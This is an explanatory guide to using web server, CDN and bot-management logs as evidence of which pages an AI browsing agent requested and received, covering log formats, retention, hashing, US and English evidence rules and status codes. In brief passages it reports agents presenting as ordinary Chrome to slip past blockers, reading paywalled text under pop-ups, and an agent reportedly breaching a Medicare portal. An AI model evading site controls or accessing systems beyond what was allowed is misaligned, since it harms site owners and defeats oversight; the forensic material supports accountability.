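# Website, CDN and bot-management logs as evidence of what a browsing agent accessed

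## What is recorded when an agent visits a website

A browsing agent is an AI system that chooses and carries out steps on websites, either by fetching pages or by controlling a browser. The sites it visits keep their own records, separate from any kept by the agent or the company running it. These records matter to anyone who needs to know which pages an agent received or whose agent it was, such as a shop that suspects an agent of using customer accounts or a company checking its agent's report of what it did.

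Suppose a user asks ChatGPT to compare two kettles in an online shop. OpenAI's *Using cloud browser in ChatGPT* lists a similar task, comparing product availability, among the uses of a browser that runs on remote servers. The agent opens the page for each kettle and recommends one. The shop never receives the user's question or the agent's answer. Its systems keep a few lines of text recording an IP address, the two product pages, the times, a description of the browser and perhaps a score for how likely it is that the visitor was automated.

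### From the agent to the shop's server

*HTTP Semantics* (Fielding, Nottingham and Reschke), the current standard for the web's main protocol, describes an exchange of messages between two programs. The client, which may be a browser or any other program that fetches pages, sends a request with a method (GET, for fetching) and a target (the kettle's page). The server responds with a three-digit status code and usually some content. A code beginning with 2 means success, 3 a redirection, 4 an error by the client and 5 an error by the server. Both messages also carry headers, which are named lines of extra information. The client names its own software in a header called the user-agent string, but it can write anything there.

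A browser that opens the kettle's page sends one request for the page and more for its pictures and scripts. HTTP does not link these requests. Fielding and colleagues define the protocol as stateless, meaning that each request can be understood on its own, and a server must not assume that two requests on the same connection come from the same client unless the connection is secured and specific to that client. Shops still need to keep track of baskets and logins, so they use cookies. A cookie is a short text that the site sends to the browser and the browser returns with later requests.

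The request leaves the agent's network through an egress address, the IP address visible to the website. If the browser runs on a provider's servers (a cloud agent), that address normally belongs to the provider or to a hosting company it rents from. If the browser runs on the user's own device (a local agent), it is normally the address of a home or office connection. Many sites put a content delivery network (CDN) next on the path, a network of servers that answers many requests from stored copies and logs them at its edge. The origin server, the site's own machine, is last on the path and produces the pages.

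When an address begins with https, the client and server encrypt their connection, so a network that only carries the traffic cannot see which page the client requests. The CDN can, because it handles the shop's end of the encrypted connection. It reads the request and either answers it or passes it to the origin over a second connection. The CDN can therefore log what the agent sent, while the origin receives only what the CDN forwards.

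Some of the evidence changes when the CDN passes a request to the origin server. An origin server behind Cloudflare, one of the largest CDNs, logs a Cloudflare address as the visitor's by default, according to Cloudflare's *Restoring original visitor IPs*. Cloudflare puts the agent's egress address in an added header, CF-Connecting-IP, which the site's operator has to configure the server to log. Cloudflare also overwrites the header that lists the compression formats the client accepts.

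For *ChatGPT agent's user-agent*, Willison (2025) set up a page that logged every header and told ChatGPT's agent to visit it. The request passed through Cloudflare and then the hosting company Heroku. It arrived with the agent's egress address, a Cloudflare machine's address, a Cloudflare request number and a cookie. One header listed the visitor's connection as encrypted, and another listed the connection into Heroku as unencrypted. The user-agent string was that of Chrome on a Mac, but a separate header listed the platform as Linux.

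### One line of an access log

An access log is a file with one line for each HTTP request a server handled. The invented line below follows the "combined" format, which Apache's *Log Files* explains. Apache is a widely used web server program. Three dots replace the middle of the long last field.

```
203.0.113.24 - - [03/Dec/2026:14:22:07 +0000] "GET /kettles/model-a HTTP/1.1" 200 48213 "-" "Mozilla/5.0 (Macintosh; Intel Mac OS X 10_15_7) ... Chrome/149.0.0.0 Safari/537.36"
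```

| Part of the line | Meaning | Where the value comes from |
|---|---|---|
| 203.0.113.24 | Address of the client | The network connection; it may be a proxy's or a CDN's address |
| First hyphen | Identity reported by the client's machine | Almost always empty, and unreliable when present |
| Second hyphen | User name | HTTP's own password system; a login through a web form leaves it empty |
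| 03/Dec/2026:14:22:07 +0000 | Time the request arrived | The server's clock |
| GET /kettles/model-a HTTP/1.1 | Method, page and protocol version | The client's request |
| 200 | Status code | The server |
| 48213 | Size of the returned content in bytes, without headers | The server |
| Hyphen in quotation marks | Referrer, the page the client reports coming from | The client's own statement |
| Mozilla/5.0 and the rest | User-agent string | The client's own statement |

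The server records the time, status and size itself, but the client supplies the user-agent string, which may be false. The string here is very common, and Educated Guesswork's *Notes on Amazon v. Perplexity* gives it in full as the one ordinary Chrome sends on a Mac. The agent in Willison's test sent the same string with an older version number, so nothing in the log line distinguishes the agent from a person using Chrome on a Mac.

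An access log can also omit requests. Apache lets a site exclude entries by rule, and the example in its documentation excludes requests for robots.txt, the file where a site publishes its rules for bots. A site that copied this example could not show from its access log whether an agent had fetched the file.

### The ways an agent can arrive

The kettle errand could have reached the shop by several routes, each with its own trail.

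A server-side fetcher is a program on the provider's machines that retrieves a page when needed to answer a user's question. OpenAI's fetcher, ChatGPT-User, sends that name in its user-agent string and uses IP addresses that OpenAI publishes. OpenAI also runs GPTBot, which gathers training data, and OAI-SearchBot, which supports ChatGPT's search features. A GPTBot visit in a log is therefore not evidence that a user asked a question. A fetcher that takes only a page's text, without its images and scripts, leaves one log line, while a browser would leave dozens.

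A cloud browser is a full browser that runs on remote servers. Google puts "Google-Agent" in the user-agent strings of the agents it hosts and publishes their address ranges. The ChatGPT agent Willison tested sent a plain Chrome string and identified itself through a cryptographic signature in other headers, so a search of the user-agent field alone would find Google's agent but miss OpenAI's. CDNs can see both kinds of traffic. Emmons (2025), in *AI Pulse*, described four OpenAI bots in the traffic of Akamai, a CDN company that sells bot defences: two crawlers, a fast-growing ChatGPT-User and a small, stable ChatGPT-Agent.

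Local agentic browsers are harder to identify in logs. Perplexity's Comet is a browser with a built-in AI agent. According to Educated Guesswork, the user's instructions go to Perplexity, whose model sends back the steps to take, but the user's own browser, not Perplexity's servers, sends every request to the website. If the agent shares the user's cookies, it acts inside the user's logged-in account. Columbia Journalism Review's *How AI Browsers Sneak Past Blockers and Paywalls* reports that Comet and OpenAI's Atlas appear in site logs as normal Chrome sessions. Atlas now matters mainly for older logs, since OpenAI's *Evolving Atlas into ChatGPT for browser-based agentic work* gave 9 August 2026 as the date Atlas would stop working.

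Some agents run as an extension in the browser a person already uses, as Anthropic's Claude for Chrome does. A website may then receive the person's clicks and the agent's with the same cookie and IP address. OpenAI also offers an extension for tasks that need the user's existing Chrome, while the built-in browser in its desktop app keeps separate browser state, according to OpenAI's *Using the built-in browser in the ChatGPT desktop app*. A returning customer who sends an agent through the built-in browser may therefore look like a new visitor.

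Finally, anyone can run an agent from a script. The person running it chooses the machine and the network, and can usually set the user-agent string as well. *FP-Agent* (Wang, Shafiq and Vekaria, 2026) tested two open-source agents of this sort, Browser Use and Skyvern, alongside five commercial ones.

The user may not know how ChatGPT carried out a task. ChatGPT automatically selects when to use the cloud browser, and OpenAI notes that it may instead use a connected app or plugin when one can complete the task directly. A user's statement that "ChatGPT looked at the shop" could therefore correspond to quite different records, and possibly to no page visit at all.

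### Four kinds of record

The origin log is the access log already described. The server that hosts the pages writes it, so it has no line for a request that the CDN answered from a stored copy.

The CDN log covers those requests as well. Cloudflare's *HTTP requests* lists more than a hundred fields that customers can collect, including the client's address, the reported user-agent string, the start and end times at the edge, the number of bytes returned and a request identifier. Two other fields hold status codes, one for Cloudflare's answer to the client and one for the origin's answer to Cloudflare. A zero in the origin's field normally means that Cloudflare answered without a response from the origin, though code that a site runs on Cloudflare's servers can also cause a zero. The log omits cookies and most headers unless the customer configures it to include them.

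Bot management software estimates whether a request is automated and records a score, a label or an action such as a block. Cloudflare's customers can buy a score for each request, and Cloudflare says that scores below 30 are commonly associated with automated traffic. The same product logs fingerprints, which are sets of technical or behavioural traits that software can use to recognise a client that does not declare itself. A score is only the vendor's estimate and can be wrong. When Wang and colleagues ran seven browsing agents against Cloudflare's bot detection, it detected one. The absence of a bot label is therefore weak evidence that a human made the visit.

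Of the four, a signed request is the strongest evidence of identity. Under Web Bot Auth, a proposed internet standard, the agent signs part of each request with a private key, and the website checks the signature against public keys that the signer publishes. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Work's Cloud browser allowlisting* states that its cloud browser signs requests this way, and that Akamai and Cloudflare, among others, automatically verify the signatures and list the traffic as ChatGPT Agent. However, the signature is sent in headers that neither Apache's combined format nor Cloudflare's default fields record. A shop that never changed its logging settings may therefore have the CDN's label but no signature to check it against.

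### An independent record, but an interested one

Unless it breaks into the server, the agent cannot delete the shop's log entry for a page it requested, or add an entry without sending a request. The same is true of the agent operator, the company or person that runs the agent and holds its internal logs. This is the main reason to want the site's record, which can contradict the agent's summary of its own work. The visitor still controls some of the text in the log, and Apache warns that a malicious client can use this to insert control characters.

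A shop can edit its own log and may have a stake in how people read it. Amazon is suing Perplexity over Comet, alleging among other things that Comet falsely identifies its agent's activity as Chrome. Educated Guesswork responds that the browsers Vivaldi and Brave also send Chrome's user-agent string much of the time, because sites often mishandle browsers they do not recognise. It adds that Amazon sells sponsored placements, which a shopping agent can ignore. Educated Guesswork openly favours letting users choose their own software, so neither side is neutral. Amazon's logs could settle whether Comet sent Chrome's string, but no log field records whether it did so as a disguise.

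A site's logs cover only what the agent does on that site. A shop's logs don't record the agent's visit to a rival shop a minute earlier, or what the model took from a page. Columbia Journalism Review describes how some publishers send the full text of an article and cover it with a subscription pop-up. A human reader sees the pop-up and an agent can read the text underneath, but the server may log the same successful response for both.

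Even an honest and competent site owner can misread the visible part of the record. About 76 seconds after ChatGPT's agent fetched Willison's test page, Microsoft's search crawler Bingbot requested the same page. The crawler of the Russian search engine Yandex visited a second test page. Willison verified both crawlers by the methods their owners recommend, concluded that ChatGPT was leaking addresses to search engines, and published the finding. A reader then asked about Crawler Hints, a Cloudflare feature that tells search engines about changed pages, which Willison had switched on. The requests were genuine and he had identified the crawlers correctly, but the site's own CDN settings had caused the link between the visits.

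### Five separate questions

Attribution is the conclusion that particular requests came from a particular agent, operator or run (one execution of an agent on one task). Trying to reach that conclusion in a single step typically leads to mistakes like Willison's. Asking five questions in order is safer, because a firm answer to one can leave the next unanswered.

1. Did a request reach the site? A line in the CDN or origin log is direct evidence that one did. A missing line is much weaker evidence that none did, given stored copies and exclusion rules.
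2. What did the site send back? The status code and the size bear on this. A success code alone does not, since Emmons reports that some of Akamai's customers serve alternate content to bots.
3. What software made the request? The user-agent string, the fingerprint and the signature all bear on this, with very different strength.
4. Whose agent was it? A valid signature ties the request to whoever holds a key published at a given web address. Meunier and Major (2026), in *HTTP Message Signatures for automated traffic*, the working draft of the standard, state that it says nothing about who operates the agent or whether anyone authorised the request.
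5. Which run, and which user, lay behind it? Cloudflare's *Bot Information for ChatGPT agent* names OpenAI as the operator but classes the agent's access as "intermediary", the term for bots that end users can control. The shop could verify that both kettle requests came from ChatGPT's agent and still not know whether one customer sent them or two.

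## Collecting the logs and keeping them fit to rely on

The shop in the kettle example may have only about two weeks to save its two log lines. Apache and nginx, another widely used web server program, write to a log file until a separate tool, usually logrotate, starts a new one. On Debian and Ubuntu Linux, the default settings keep fourteen old daily files and delete anything older. A complaint can arrive long after that. Information Age reported in November 2026 that an OpenAI agent breached an Australian Medicare data portal in June and that the government learned of it only in September.

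### The order of work

Deletion carries on while people decide what to do, so the order of the steps matters.

1. List every system that saw the traffic, and who controls it. For the shop this means the CDN, any firewall or bot management product, any load balancer (a machine that shares requests among several servers), the origin server and the database of logins and baskets. The shop may not deal with the CDN directly. Salesforce's *eCDN Logpush Log Event Fields* describes CDN logs for shops that Salesforce hosts, and tells them to ask their Salesforce account team to enable the bot score.
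2. Stop the deletion. Suspend log rotation's delete step, storage expiry rules and privacy clean-up jobs for the period in question, and ask outside providers in writing to do the same. In US federal civil cases, a court can order remedies against a party that expected a lawsuit and failed to take reasonable steps to keep electronic records.
3. Export the raw records. Take whole files in their original format, for a period wider than the suspected visit. A spreadsheet program may reformat times and round long identifiers, so it is a poor tool for this. Copy the server's configuration too, because it determines what each column means and which requests the log leaves out.
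4. Record each system's time zone and clock source, and compare its clock with a reference clock.
5. Hash every file (calculate a short digital fingerprint of its contents), then do the analysis on a second copy. Hash only closed files. Apache goes on writing to an open log even after someone renames it, and the next line would change the hash.
6. Write down who copied each file, from which machine, with which command and when, and who has had access to it since.

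### What exists by default

The CDN may have no logs to collect. Cloudflare's Logpush service delivers full logs to storage that the customer provides. Cloudflare states that Logpush offers no storage or search and aims to send logs on as quickly as they arrive. A shop that never set up a destination therefore can't retrieve last month's requests from Logpush. An older service, Logpull, lets customers fetch logs from Cloudflare, but it has traditionally kept them for only about a week, and only for customers who had turned retention on.

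Customers must also set up logging in advance on CloudFront, the CDN run by Amazon's cloud business AWS. AWS's *Configure standard logging (v2)* describes how the customer turns logging on and picks a destination, such as Amazon's S3 storage. Files in S3 stay there until somebody or an expiry rule deletes them, so the customer decides how long to keep them. AWS's *Standard logging reference* says that a log file usually arrives within an hour of the events in it.

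CloudFront's logs can also have gaps. AWS delivers them on a best-effort basis, warns that an entry may arrive long after the request or in rare cases never, and advises customers not to treat the logs as a complete record of requests. A missing entry for the second kettle page is therefore only weak evidence that the agent never opened it. The AWS bill provides a partial check because it includes requests whose log entries went missing. If the bill lists more requests than the log, some entries are missing, but the comparison can't identify which ones.

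Fastly and Akamai, two other large CDNs, also stream logs to storage that the customer sets up, and Akamai lets customers send only a percentage of the log lines. The console for AWS WAF, Amazon's web firewall, shows a sample of requests from the previous three hours, but AWS WAF keeps a full log only if the customer has enabled one.

A sample like this is easy to mistake for a log. Cloudflare's analytics dashboards also estimate totals from a sample when traffic is heavy, which is fine for traffic trends but nearly useless for finding a particular visit. If a dashboard keeps each request independently with a probability of 1%, it has a one in ten thousand chance (0.01 × 0.01) of holding both kettle requests and about a 98% chance (0.99 × 0.99) of holding neither. Anyone given a dashboard screenshot as proof that an agent did not visit should first ask for the sampling rate.

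### Fields to switch on beforehand

A complete log may still lack important fields, which can't be added after the visit. According to Cloudflare's *Datasets*, the available fields depend on the customer's subscription plan, and custom fields for HTTP requests are available only in Logpush. CloudFront has let customers select individual fields since November 2024, according to AWS's *Amazon CloudFront now supports additional log formats and destinations for access logs* (2024), so CloudFront logs from different shops may contain different fields.

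| Field | Use | What the site has to do first |
|---|---|---|
| Full request headers, including any signature | Checking a declared or signed identity | Add custom fields at the CDN, or change the log format at the origin |
| TLS fingerprint, a summary of the options a client offers when it opens an encrypted connection | Suggesting what kind of software connected | Buy the bot management product, at Cloudflare |
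| Bot score, and the method behind it | Recording the vendor's estimate | Buy the product and ask the account team to enable the fields |
| Cache status | Showing whether the CDN answered from a stored copy | Include the field in the log job |
| Request identifier | Matching a CDN line to the origin's line for the same request | Log it at both ends |
| Cookies | Linking requests to a session or account | Switch cookie logging on |

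The TLS fingerprint has to come from the CDN, because the origin's encrypted connection is with the CDN, not the agent. The request identifier is the easiest of these fields to collect and perhaps the most useful. Cloudflare sends it to the origin in a header that ordinary log formats don't record. Without it, an investigator has to match CDN and origin log lines by time and page address, which is guesswork on a busy page. AWS's *Configure standard logging (legacy)* explains that CloudFront's older logging system also has an option to log cookies. A cookie can give whoever holds it access to a customer's account, so logs that contain cookies need tighter protection.

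### How records lose detail

Many sites shorten IP addresses for privacy, typically by replacing the last number with zero. The agent's 203.0.113.24 becomes 203.0.113.0, as do the other 255 addresses in its block. An investigator can still check the shortened address against an operator's published ranges if a range covers the whole block, but not if it covers only sixteen addresses within it. Other sites replace each address with a hash. If they used no secret key, anyone can recover an IPv4 address by hashing all 4.3 billion possible addresses and looking for a match.

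European privacy law also limits how long a site may keep personal data, which generally includes IP addresses. A hold should therefore cover a defined period and purpose. It would be hard to justify keeping every visitor's records forever in case some visitors were agents.

A proxy can cause the log to record a wrong address even if no one intends to deceive. Proxies commonly pass on the visitor's address in a header called X-Forwarded-For, and each proxy appends the address from which it received the request. A client can set this header itself before the request reaches the first proxy. If the agent sends 198.51.100.7 in the header, the server receives "198.51.100.7, 203.0.113.24", and a server configured to log the first entry records an address the agent chose. The configuration file from step 3 shows which entry the server logged.

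Clocks drift, and logs from different systems may use different time zones. If the origin's clock runs 90 seconds slow, it records a request for a kettle page at 14:20:37 when the CDN records it at 14:22:07. An error of that size could reverse the order of visits such as those by ChatGPT's agent and Bingbot in Willison's test, which were 76 seconds apart. To measure the difference, the investigator uses shared request identifiers to match requests across the two logs, subtracts one time from the other for each match, and takes the median. The result includes the request's travel time between the two machines, which is normally well under a second, so a difference of minutes or whole hours points to a clock or time-zone error. The correction belongs in a separate column, with the original times unchanged.

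### What a hash proves

SHA-256, the usual hashing method, turns a file of any size into a 64-character hash. Changing one digit of one IP address produces a completely different hash, and nobody has found a practical way to make two different files with the same one. If the shop hashes its log on 5 December and the file produced in court a year later has the same hash, the file has not changed since.

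The match is not evidence of what happened on 4 December. If an employee had added a false line that day, the hash would still match. The hash also contains no date, so the shop could edit the file in March, calculate a new hash and write "5 December" beside it. The shop can address this by giving the hash immediately to someone outside its control, such as the other side's lawyers or a timestamping service.

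An append-only log protects the earlier period. In one common design, each entry's hash covers the new line together with the hash before it:

h₁ = H(line 1), h₂ = H(h₁, line 2), h₃ = H(h₂, line 3), and so on.

Editing line 2 changes h₂ and every hash after it. Whoever runs the system could still recalculate the whole chain, so this method also depends on an outsider holding a recent hash. Storage that prevents changes is a simpler option. In one S3 mode, not even the account's owner can delete a file or shorten its retention period before that period ends.

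The CDN writes its logs but delivers them to storage that the shop normally controls, where the shop can edit its copy, so they are not equivalent to evidence from a neutral third party. They are more reliable if they went straight into locked storage or into an account that someone else runs. Agreement between the CDN log and the origin log also helps, since a forger would have to alter both consistently. These measures guard against later changes, but an entry may still have been wrong when the server first wrote it, for example because the clock was wrong or the X-Forwarded-For address was forged.

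### Getting a log into evidence in the United States

A US federal court asks whether the log is what the shop says it is (authentication) and whether the rule against hearsay excludes it. Hearsay is an out-of-court statement offered to prove that what it asserts is true. Rule 803(6) of the Federal Rules of Evidence makes an exception for business records. Someone with knowledge must have made the record, or supplied the information for it, at or near the time of the event. The business must also have kept the record in the course of a regular activity and routinely made such records. The opponent can still have the record excluded by showing that its source or the circumstances in which it was made make it untrustworthy.

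An access log that has run continuously for years fits the business-records exception to the hearsay rule well. A log that a shop switched on after a dispute with an agent operator began is easier to challenge. Some courts hold that purely machine-made data is not hearsay, because no person made a statement. On either view, the log is good evidence that the site received a particular user-agent string, but it doesn't show whether the string was accurate.

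Authentication has a low threshold. Rule 901 asks for enough evidence to support a finding that the item is what its proponent says it is. A witness who knows the item can supply this, and so can evidence that describes a process or system and shows that it produces an accurate result. Under Rule 902 a written certificate can replace the live witness:

- Rule 902(11) covers business records, with a certificate that the conditions of Rule 803(6) are met.
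- Rule 902(13) covers records generated by an electronic process or system, where a qualified person certifies that it produces an accurate result.
- Rule 902(14) covers data copied from a device or file, where a qualified person certifies the copy, normally by matching hashes.

The shop might use all three, one for the log as a business record, one for the way its server writes lines and one for the exported copy. It has to give the other side written notice and a chance to inspect the material before trial.

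Courts sometimes find certificates inadequate. *On the Potential Abrogation of Federal Rule of Evidence 901(b)(9)*, an essay in the Texas Law Review, examined 19 federal opinions from January 2020 to April 2026 that discuss authentication by describing a process or system. The evidence was admissible or potentially admissible in 12 of them. In one of the other cases, a Mississippi court refused to treat a delivery truck's tracking data as self-authenticating because the certificates did not address the system's accuracy. In another, a New York court refused to admit spreadsheets of encrypted messages as a category because the government's certificate did nothing to establish their origins or reliability.

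The essay argues that courts in such cases treat the harder question of reliability as part of the easier question of authenticity. Since an investigator can't choose the judge, it is safer to write a certificate that explains how the system produces its log lines and how anyone checked them than one that only states that the file is genuine. Another option, mentioned in 13 of the 19 opinions, is testimony from a knowledgeable witness. In one appeal, the court accepted Apple AirTag data through a witness who did not know how the device worked internally. The sample is small and includes only disputes that reached a written opinion.

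### Raw lines and bot verdicts

A bot score differs from a log line such as "this address requested this page at 14:22:07" because it is a conclusion that software has drawn from the request. One of Cloudflare's log fields names the engine that produced each score, such as heuristics (hand-written rules), machine learning, behavioural analysis or "Verified Bot". The shop should keep this field with the score, since explaining why a request matched a written rule is much easier than explaining a trained model's output. It should also keep the headers, fingerprint and timing, so that an expert can reach a conclusion without the score.

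In a 2021 dispute between a grocery and the government, a New York federal court suggested that authenticating an algorithm's output would require an expert report, but authenticating the underlying data would not. For the shop, that could mean a server administrator can introduce the log, but introducing the bot score would take someone who understands the vendor's system.

The rules do not clearly require that person to appear. The Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules (2026), which drafts changes to the federal rules, explains that Rule 702 requires a party to show that expert testimony is reliable, including any AI the expert relied on. But Rule 702 does not clearly apply when AI output is submitted with a certificate or through a witness who merely "pressed the button". The committee's proposed Rule 707 would cover those cases. The version published for comment in August 2025 applied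 to "machine-generated" evidence that would count as expert testimony if a witness gave it, but not to the output of simple scientific instruments. Most commentators thought "machine-generated" was too broad.

The revised draft of May 2026 applies to the output of artificial intelligence, which it defines as a machine-based system that can, for objectives set by people, "make predictions, recommendations or decisions influencing real or virtual environments". This appears to cover a bot score that leads a firewall to block a visitor, but not an ordinary log line, which contains no prediction. The shop would normally need an expert to explain how the system reliably produced the score, though in exceptional cases a court could accept other proof, such as convincing validation tests. A Rule 902(13) certificate would not be enough, because it establishes that the record is authentic, not that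 the score is reliable.

Under the draft's accompanying note, a court would ask, among other things, whether independent evaluators have tested the system in circumstances like those of the case, what records it keeps and whether anyone can reproduce its output. Wang and colleagues independently tested Cloudflare's detection, which caught one of seven browsing agents. Their test measured how often the software misses agents, but a shop relying on a finding that a visitor was a bot would need to know how often the software labels human visitors as bots.

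Rule 707 is not law and may never be. The committee decided in May 2026 not to put the revised draft out for comment, and the Texas Law Review essay says the rule could take effect in December 2029 at the earliest. The American Bar Association thinks the rule is redundant, according to Lexvisio's *Federal Rules Committee Still Reviewing AI Expert Witnesses* (2026), but the American Civil Liberties Union told the committee that AI evidence is already reaching courts without experts. *Suggested Topics and Questions for Consideration by the Advisory Committee*, by LCJ, a coalition of companies and defence lawyers, describes a symposium scheduled for October 2026 on whether the rule is needed. Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* describes officials as "inching toward mothballing" the project.

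The law professor Jeffrey Bellin proposes a different solution, which is to extend the definition of hearsay to statements by AI (abstract in Solum (2026), *Bellin on Evidence Law's AI Problem*). Unless an exception applied, a shop employee then couldn't repeat a bot detector's conclusion in court, just as they couldn't repeat what a colleague said. The committee doubts that hearsay law fits, because its remedy is cross-examination and nobody can cross-examine an AI process. For now, a careful party will treat a bot detector's conclusion as expert opinion even where no rule clearly requires it.

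### The English presumption

The UK government's *Use of evidence generated by software in criminal proceedings* (2025) explains how courts in England and Wales came to presume that a computer was operating correctly. From 1984, anyone offering a computer-produced document in a criminal case had to show that the computer had been working properly. Parliament repealed that requirement in 1999 on the Law Commission's recommendation, and the presumption has applied since 2000. If the other side shows that the software may have malfunctioned, the party relying on the evidence has to prove that it worked. A user accused based on a shop's logs would therefore have to find grounds to doubt a system that only the shop and its CDN can inspect.

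The government reopened the question after the Post Office scandal, in which courts relied on evidence from faulty accounting software called Horizon to wrongly convict hundreds of people who ran local post offices. It is uncertain how much the presumption contributed. Post Office Scandal's *Proposed amendment to legal presumption about the reliability of computers* says that, to its writer's knowledge, nobody ever quoted the presumption in one of those cases, though critics argue that it effectively reverses the burden of proof.

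In its call for evidence, which closed in April 2025, the government proposed to limit any reform to evidence that software generates and exclude evidence that a device merely captures or records. Its examples for reform include automated fraud detection, which a bot verdict closely resembles. A raw access log looks more like the examples it would exclude, such as emails and reports of a phone's contents, but the government did not mention server logs and asked whether it had drawn the line in the right place.

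Members of the House of Lords have tried to move faster. Hansard's *Victims and Courts Bill Debate* (2026) records a February amendment that would require prosecutors to reasonably demonstrate that the hardware and software they rely on are reliable. In March, according to Hansard, a peer complained that the outcome "leaves in place the absurdity that computer evidence is held to be reliable". Hansard also records a debate on an earlier bill in which the mover of a similar amendment described the presumption as part of civil law too. A dispute between a shop and an agent operator would normally be a civil case.

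## Working out which pages the agent received

The shop in the kettle example has saved its logs, and one line records a GET request for kettle A's page with the status code 200. Writing in a complaint that the agent "saw" the page would combine four claims, each of which needs different evidence.

| Claim | Meaning for the kettle page | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Requested | The agent's software asked for the page | A line in the CDN or origin log |
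| Delivered | The shop's systems sent that software the full content | The status, size and completion fields of the line |
| Rendered | A browser ran the page's code and laid the page out | A report that a script on the page sends back |
| Passed to the model | The agent's language model received some or all of the content | Normally the agent operator's records |

An ordinary access log can be evidence that the agent requested the page and that the shop delivered it. Rendering is recorded only if the page contains a script that reports back. After delivery, the agent's software may shorten or discard the page before the model reads anything, without involving the shop's servers.

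A server logs what it sent to the next machine on the path. For an origin server behind a CDN, that machine is the CDN, so the origin log alone can't show that the CDN passed the content on to the agent.

### Status codes

The meaning of a status code depends on the request method. A 200 in response to a GET request normally comes with the page. A HEAD request asks only for the headers that describe the page, and Fielding and colleagues forbid the server to send any content in reply, so a 200 for a HEAD request does not mean the agent received the page. Programs use HEAD to test links or check whether a page has changed.

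| Status | What the site sent | What to check next |
|---|---|---|
| 200 for a GET | Content, usually the page | Whether the size fits the real page |
| 200 for a HEAD | Headers only | A later GET for the same address |
| 206 | Part of a file | Which part |
| 301, 302, 303, 307 or 308 | A different address to go to | A request for that address |
| 304 | Confirmation that the client's stored copy is still valid | An earlier delivery |
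| 403 | A refusal, often with an error page | Which system refused |
| 429 | A refusal because the client sent too many requests | A later, successful attempt |

A 206 response can contain a very small part of a file. In an example from MDN's *HTTP range requests*, a page on Mozilla's reference site for web developers, a server sends the first 1,024 bytes of a 146,515-byte image, less than 1% of it. CloudFront's logs include the start and end of the requested range, according to AWS's *Amazon CloudFront now provides seven new data fields in access logs* (2019). If an agent downloads a kettle's manual in pieces, the investigator has to put the ranges together and check for gaps before claiming that the agent received the whole manual.

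An agent that is redirected may never receive the page it asked for. If the shop has withdrawn kettle B and redirects its page to the list of kettles, the log has a 302 for kettle B and then a 200 for the list. An ordinary log doesn't link the two lines, so the investigator has to match them by time and client. If the redirect leads to another company's site, the second request isn't in the shop's log.

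A 304 is the hardest code to interpret. A browser that has stored a copy of a page can ask the server to send the page again only if it has changed. As MDN's *304 Not Modified* explains, the response has no body and confirms that the stored copy is still valid. The agent can then use the whole page although the shop sent none of it that day, and the original delivery may be in an older log. However, a 304 doesn't prove that the client had a copy. The browser identifies its copy by a version tag that the server issued earlier, which is usually hard to guess, or by a date, which any client can make up. A browser can also reuse a recent copy without asking the server, which leaves no line in the log.

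The error page sent with a 403 or 429 refusal has a size, so a byte count above zero is not evidence that the agent received the page it requested. An agent may retry after a 429, leaving several refusals and then a 200 for the same address, and only the 200 entry supports a claim that the page was delivered.

### Byte counts and broken transfers

A server chooses the status code before it sends the page, so the code stays at 200 even if the agent disconnects halfway through. CloudFront also logs a result for each request, and according to AWS, a status of 200 with the result "Error" means the client disconnected before receiving all the bytes. Someone who filters the log by status alone would count this as a delivery, and someone who filters by result could mistake it for a server fault. Apache can also record that a client disconnected early, but only if the site has added that option to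 its log format.

Without such a field, the investigator can compare the size with other deliveries of the same page at about the same time. The comparison is valid only if the sizes measure the same thing. According to Cloudflare's *edgeResponseBytes and cacheResponseBytes discrepancy*, both fields count the page's content as Cloudflare delivered it to the client, not as it arrived from the origin. If the origin logs 48,213 bytes for kettle A's page and the CDN logs 11,870, the CDN may simply have compressed the page, so the difference alone doesn't indicate a broken transfer.

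Headers cause a similar problem because Cloudflare's EdgeResponseBytes includes them, so it is above zero even for a HEAD request or a 304. EdgeResponseBodyBytes counts only the content, which makes it better for this purpose. Tencent's CDN, EdgeOne, also has a field called EdgeResponseBytes, but its total includes the data exchanged to set up the encrypted connection. A shop that switched from one CDN to the other between two visits can't use that field to compare the visits.

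### A success code without the page

A complete, full-sized response with a 200 status code can still contain a different page from the one the agent requested. *Identifying AI Web Scrapers Using Canary Tokens* (Seiden, Kim and colleagues, 2026) describes some blocking tools that return an error such as 403 and others that return a decoy page or a CAPTCHA, a test meant to tell people from programs. Some bot defences send CAPTCHA pages with a success code.

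The size of a response often shows that the site sent a challenge page instead of the page requested. Suppose an agent requests two kettle pages that are normally about 12,000 bytes each after compression, but the log records exactly 3,412 bytes for both responses. Two different products are unlikely to have pages of identical size, and a single challenge page sent twice would explain the match. If the agent passed the challenge, the log should contain requests for the challenge's scripts, followed by a second GET for each kettle page with a normal size. If a page has no second GET, the agent probably never received it. The firewall's record of its actions can confirm this. Comparing sizes also helps to find login forms and "no longer available" notices that a site sends with a 200.

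The site's owner may not know about the blocking. *Get In, Decide, Prove* (2026), a study of how well online shops work for AI shoppers, reports that one large network now blocks by default any bot it classifies as an agent from pages that carry advertising on new domains. An owner could therefore say in good faith that the site lets agents in, while the CDN's log records many refusals.

### Probes and prefetching

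The number of log lines is a poor guide to the number of pages an agent read. In *Developer Experience with AI Coding Agents*, Borysenko (2026) gave 15 AI tools the same short prompt, asking each to get the documentation at one address, and logged every request that reached the server. Nine tools sent one request per prompt, four sent two, one sent three and one sent four. Each tool's count was the same in all three trials.

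The extra requests differed between tools. Cursor and Antigravity, two coding agents, sent a HEAD request before their GET. Claude and Mistral's assistant requested robots.txt as well as the page, and Claude did so from a separate IP address, so grouping the log by address would split one prompt into two apparent visitors. The coding agent Cline also looked for files that describe the site's programming interface, so someone reading the log might conclude that the user was interested in those files when they had asked only for one page. The tests used a single site in February and March 2026, and newer versions of the tools may behave differently.

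A browser may also make extra requests by prefetching pages, which means downloading them before anyone clicks so that links open faster. The shop then delivers a page that may never appear on screen. Chrome marks these requests with a Sec-Purpose header, but the combined log format leaves it out, so a prefetch of kettle C looks much the same in the log as a decision to open it.

### A constructed example with two logs

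The origin and CDN logs of one visit can differ so much that they appear to describe different visitors. In this invented example, an agent visits an online shop in a browser that has been used there before. The shop lets the CDN store its list of kettles but not the product pages, because their prices change. A firewall rule at the CDN blocks automated clients from customer accounts.

| CDN line | Request | Cache status | Status sent to agent | Content sent to agent (bytes) | Origin log |
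|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | GET /kettles | hit | 200 | 9,104 | No line |
| 2–9 | GET for eight images, scripts and style sheets | hit | 200 | 1,300 to 86,000 each | No line |
| 10 | GET /kettles/model-a | dynamic | 200 | 11,870 | 200, 48,213 bytes |
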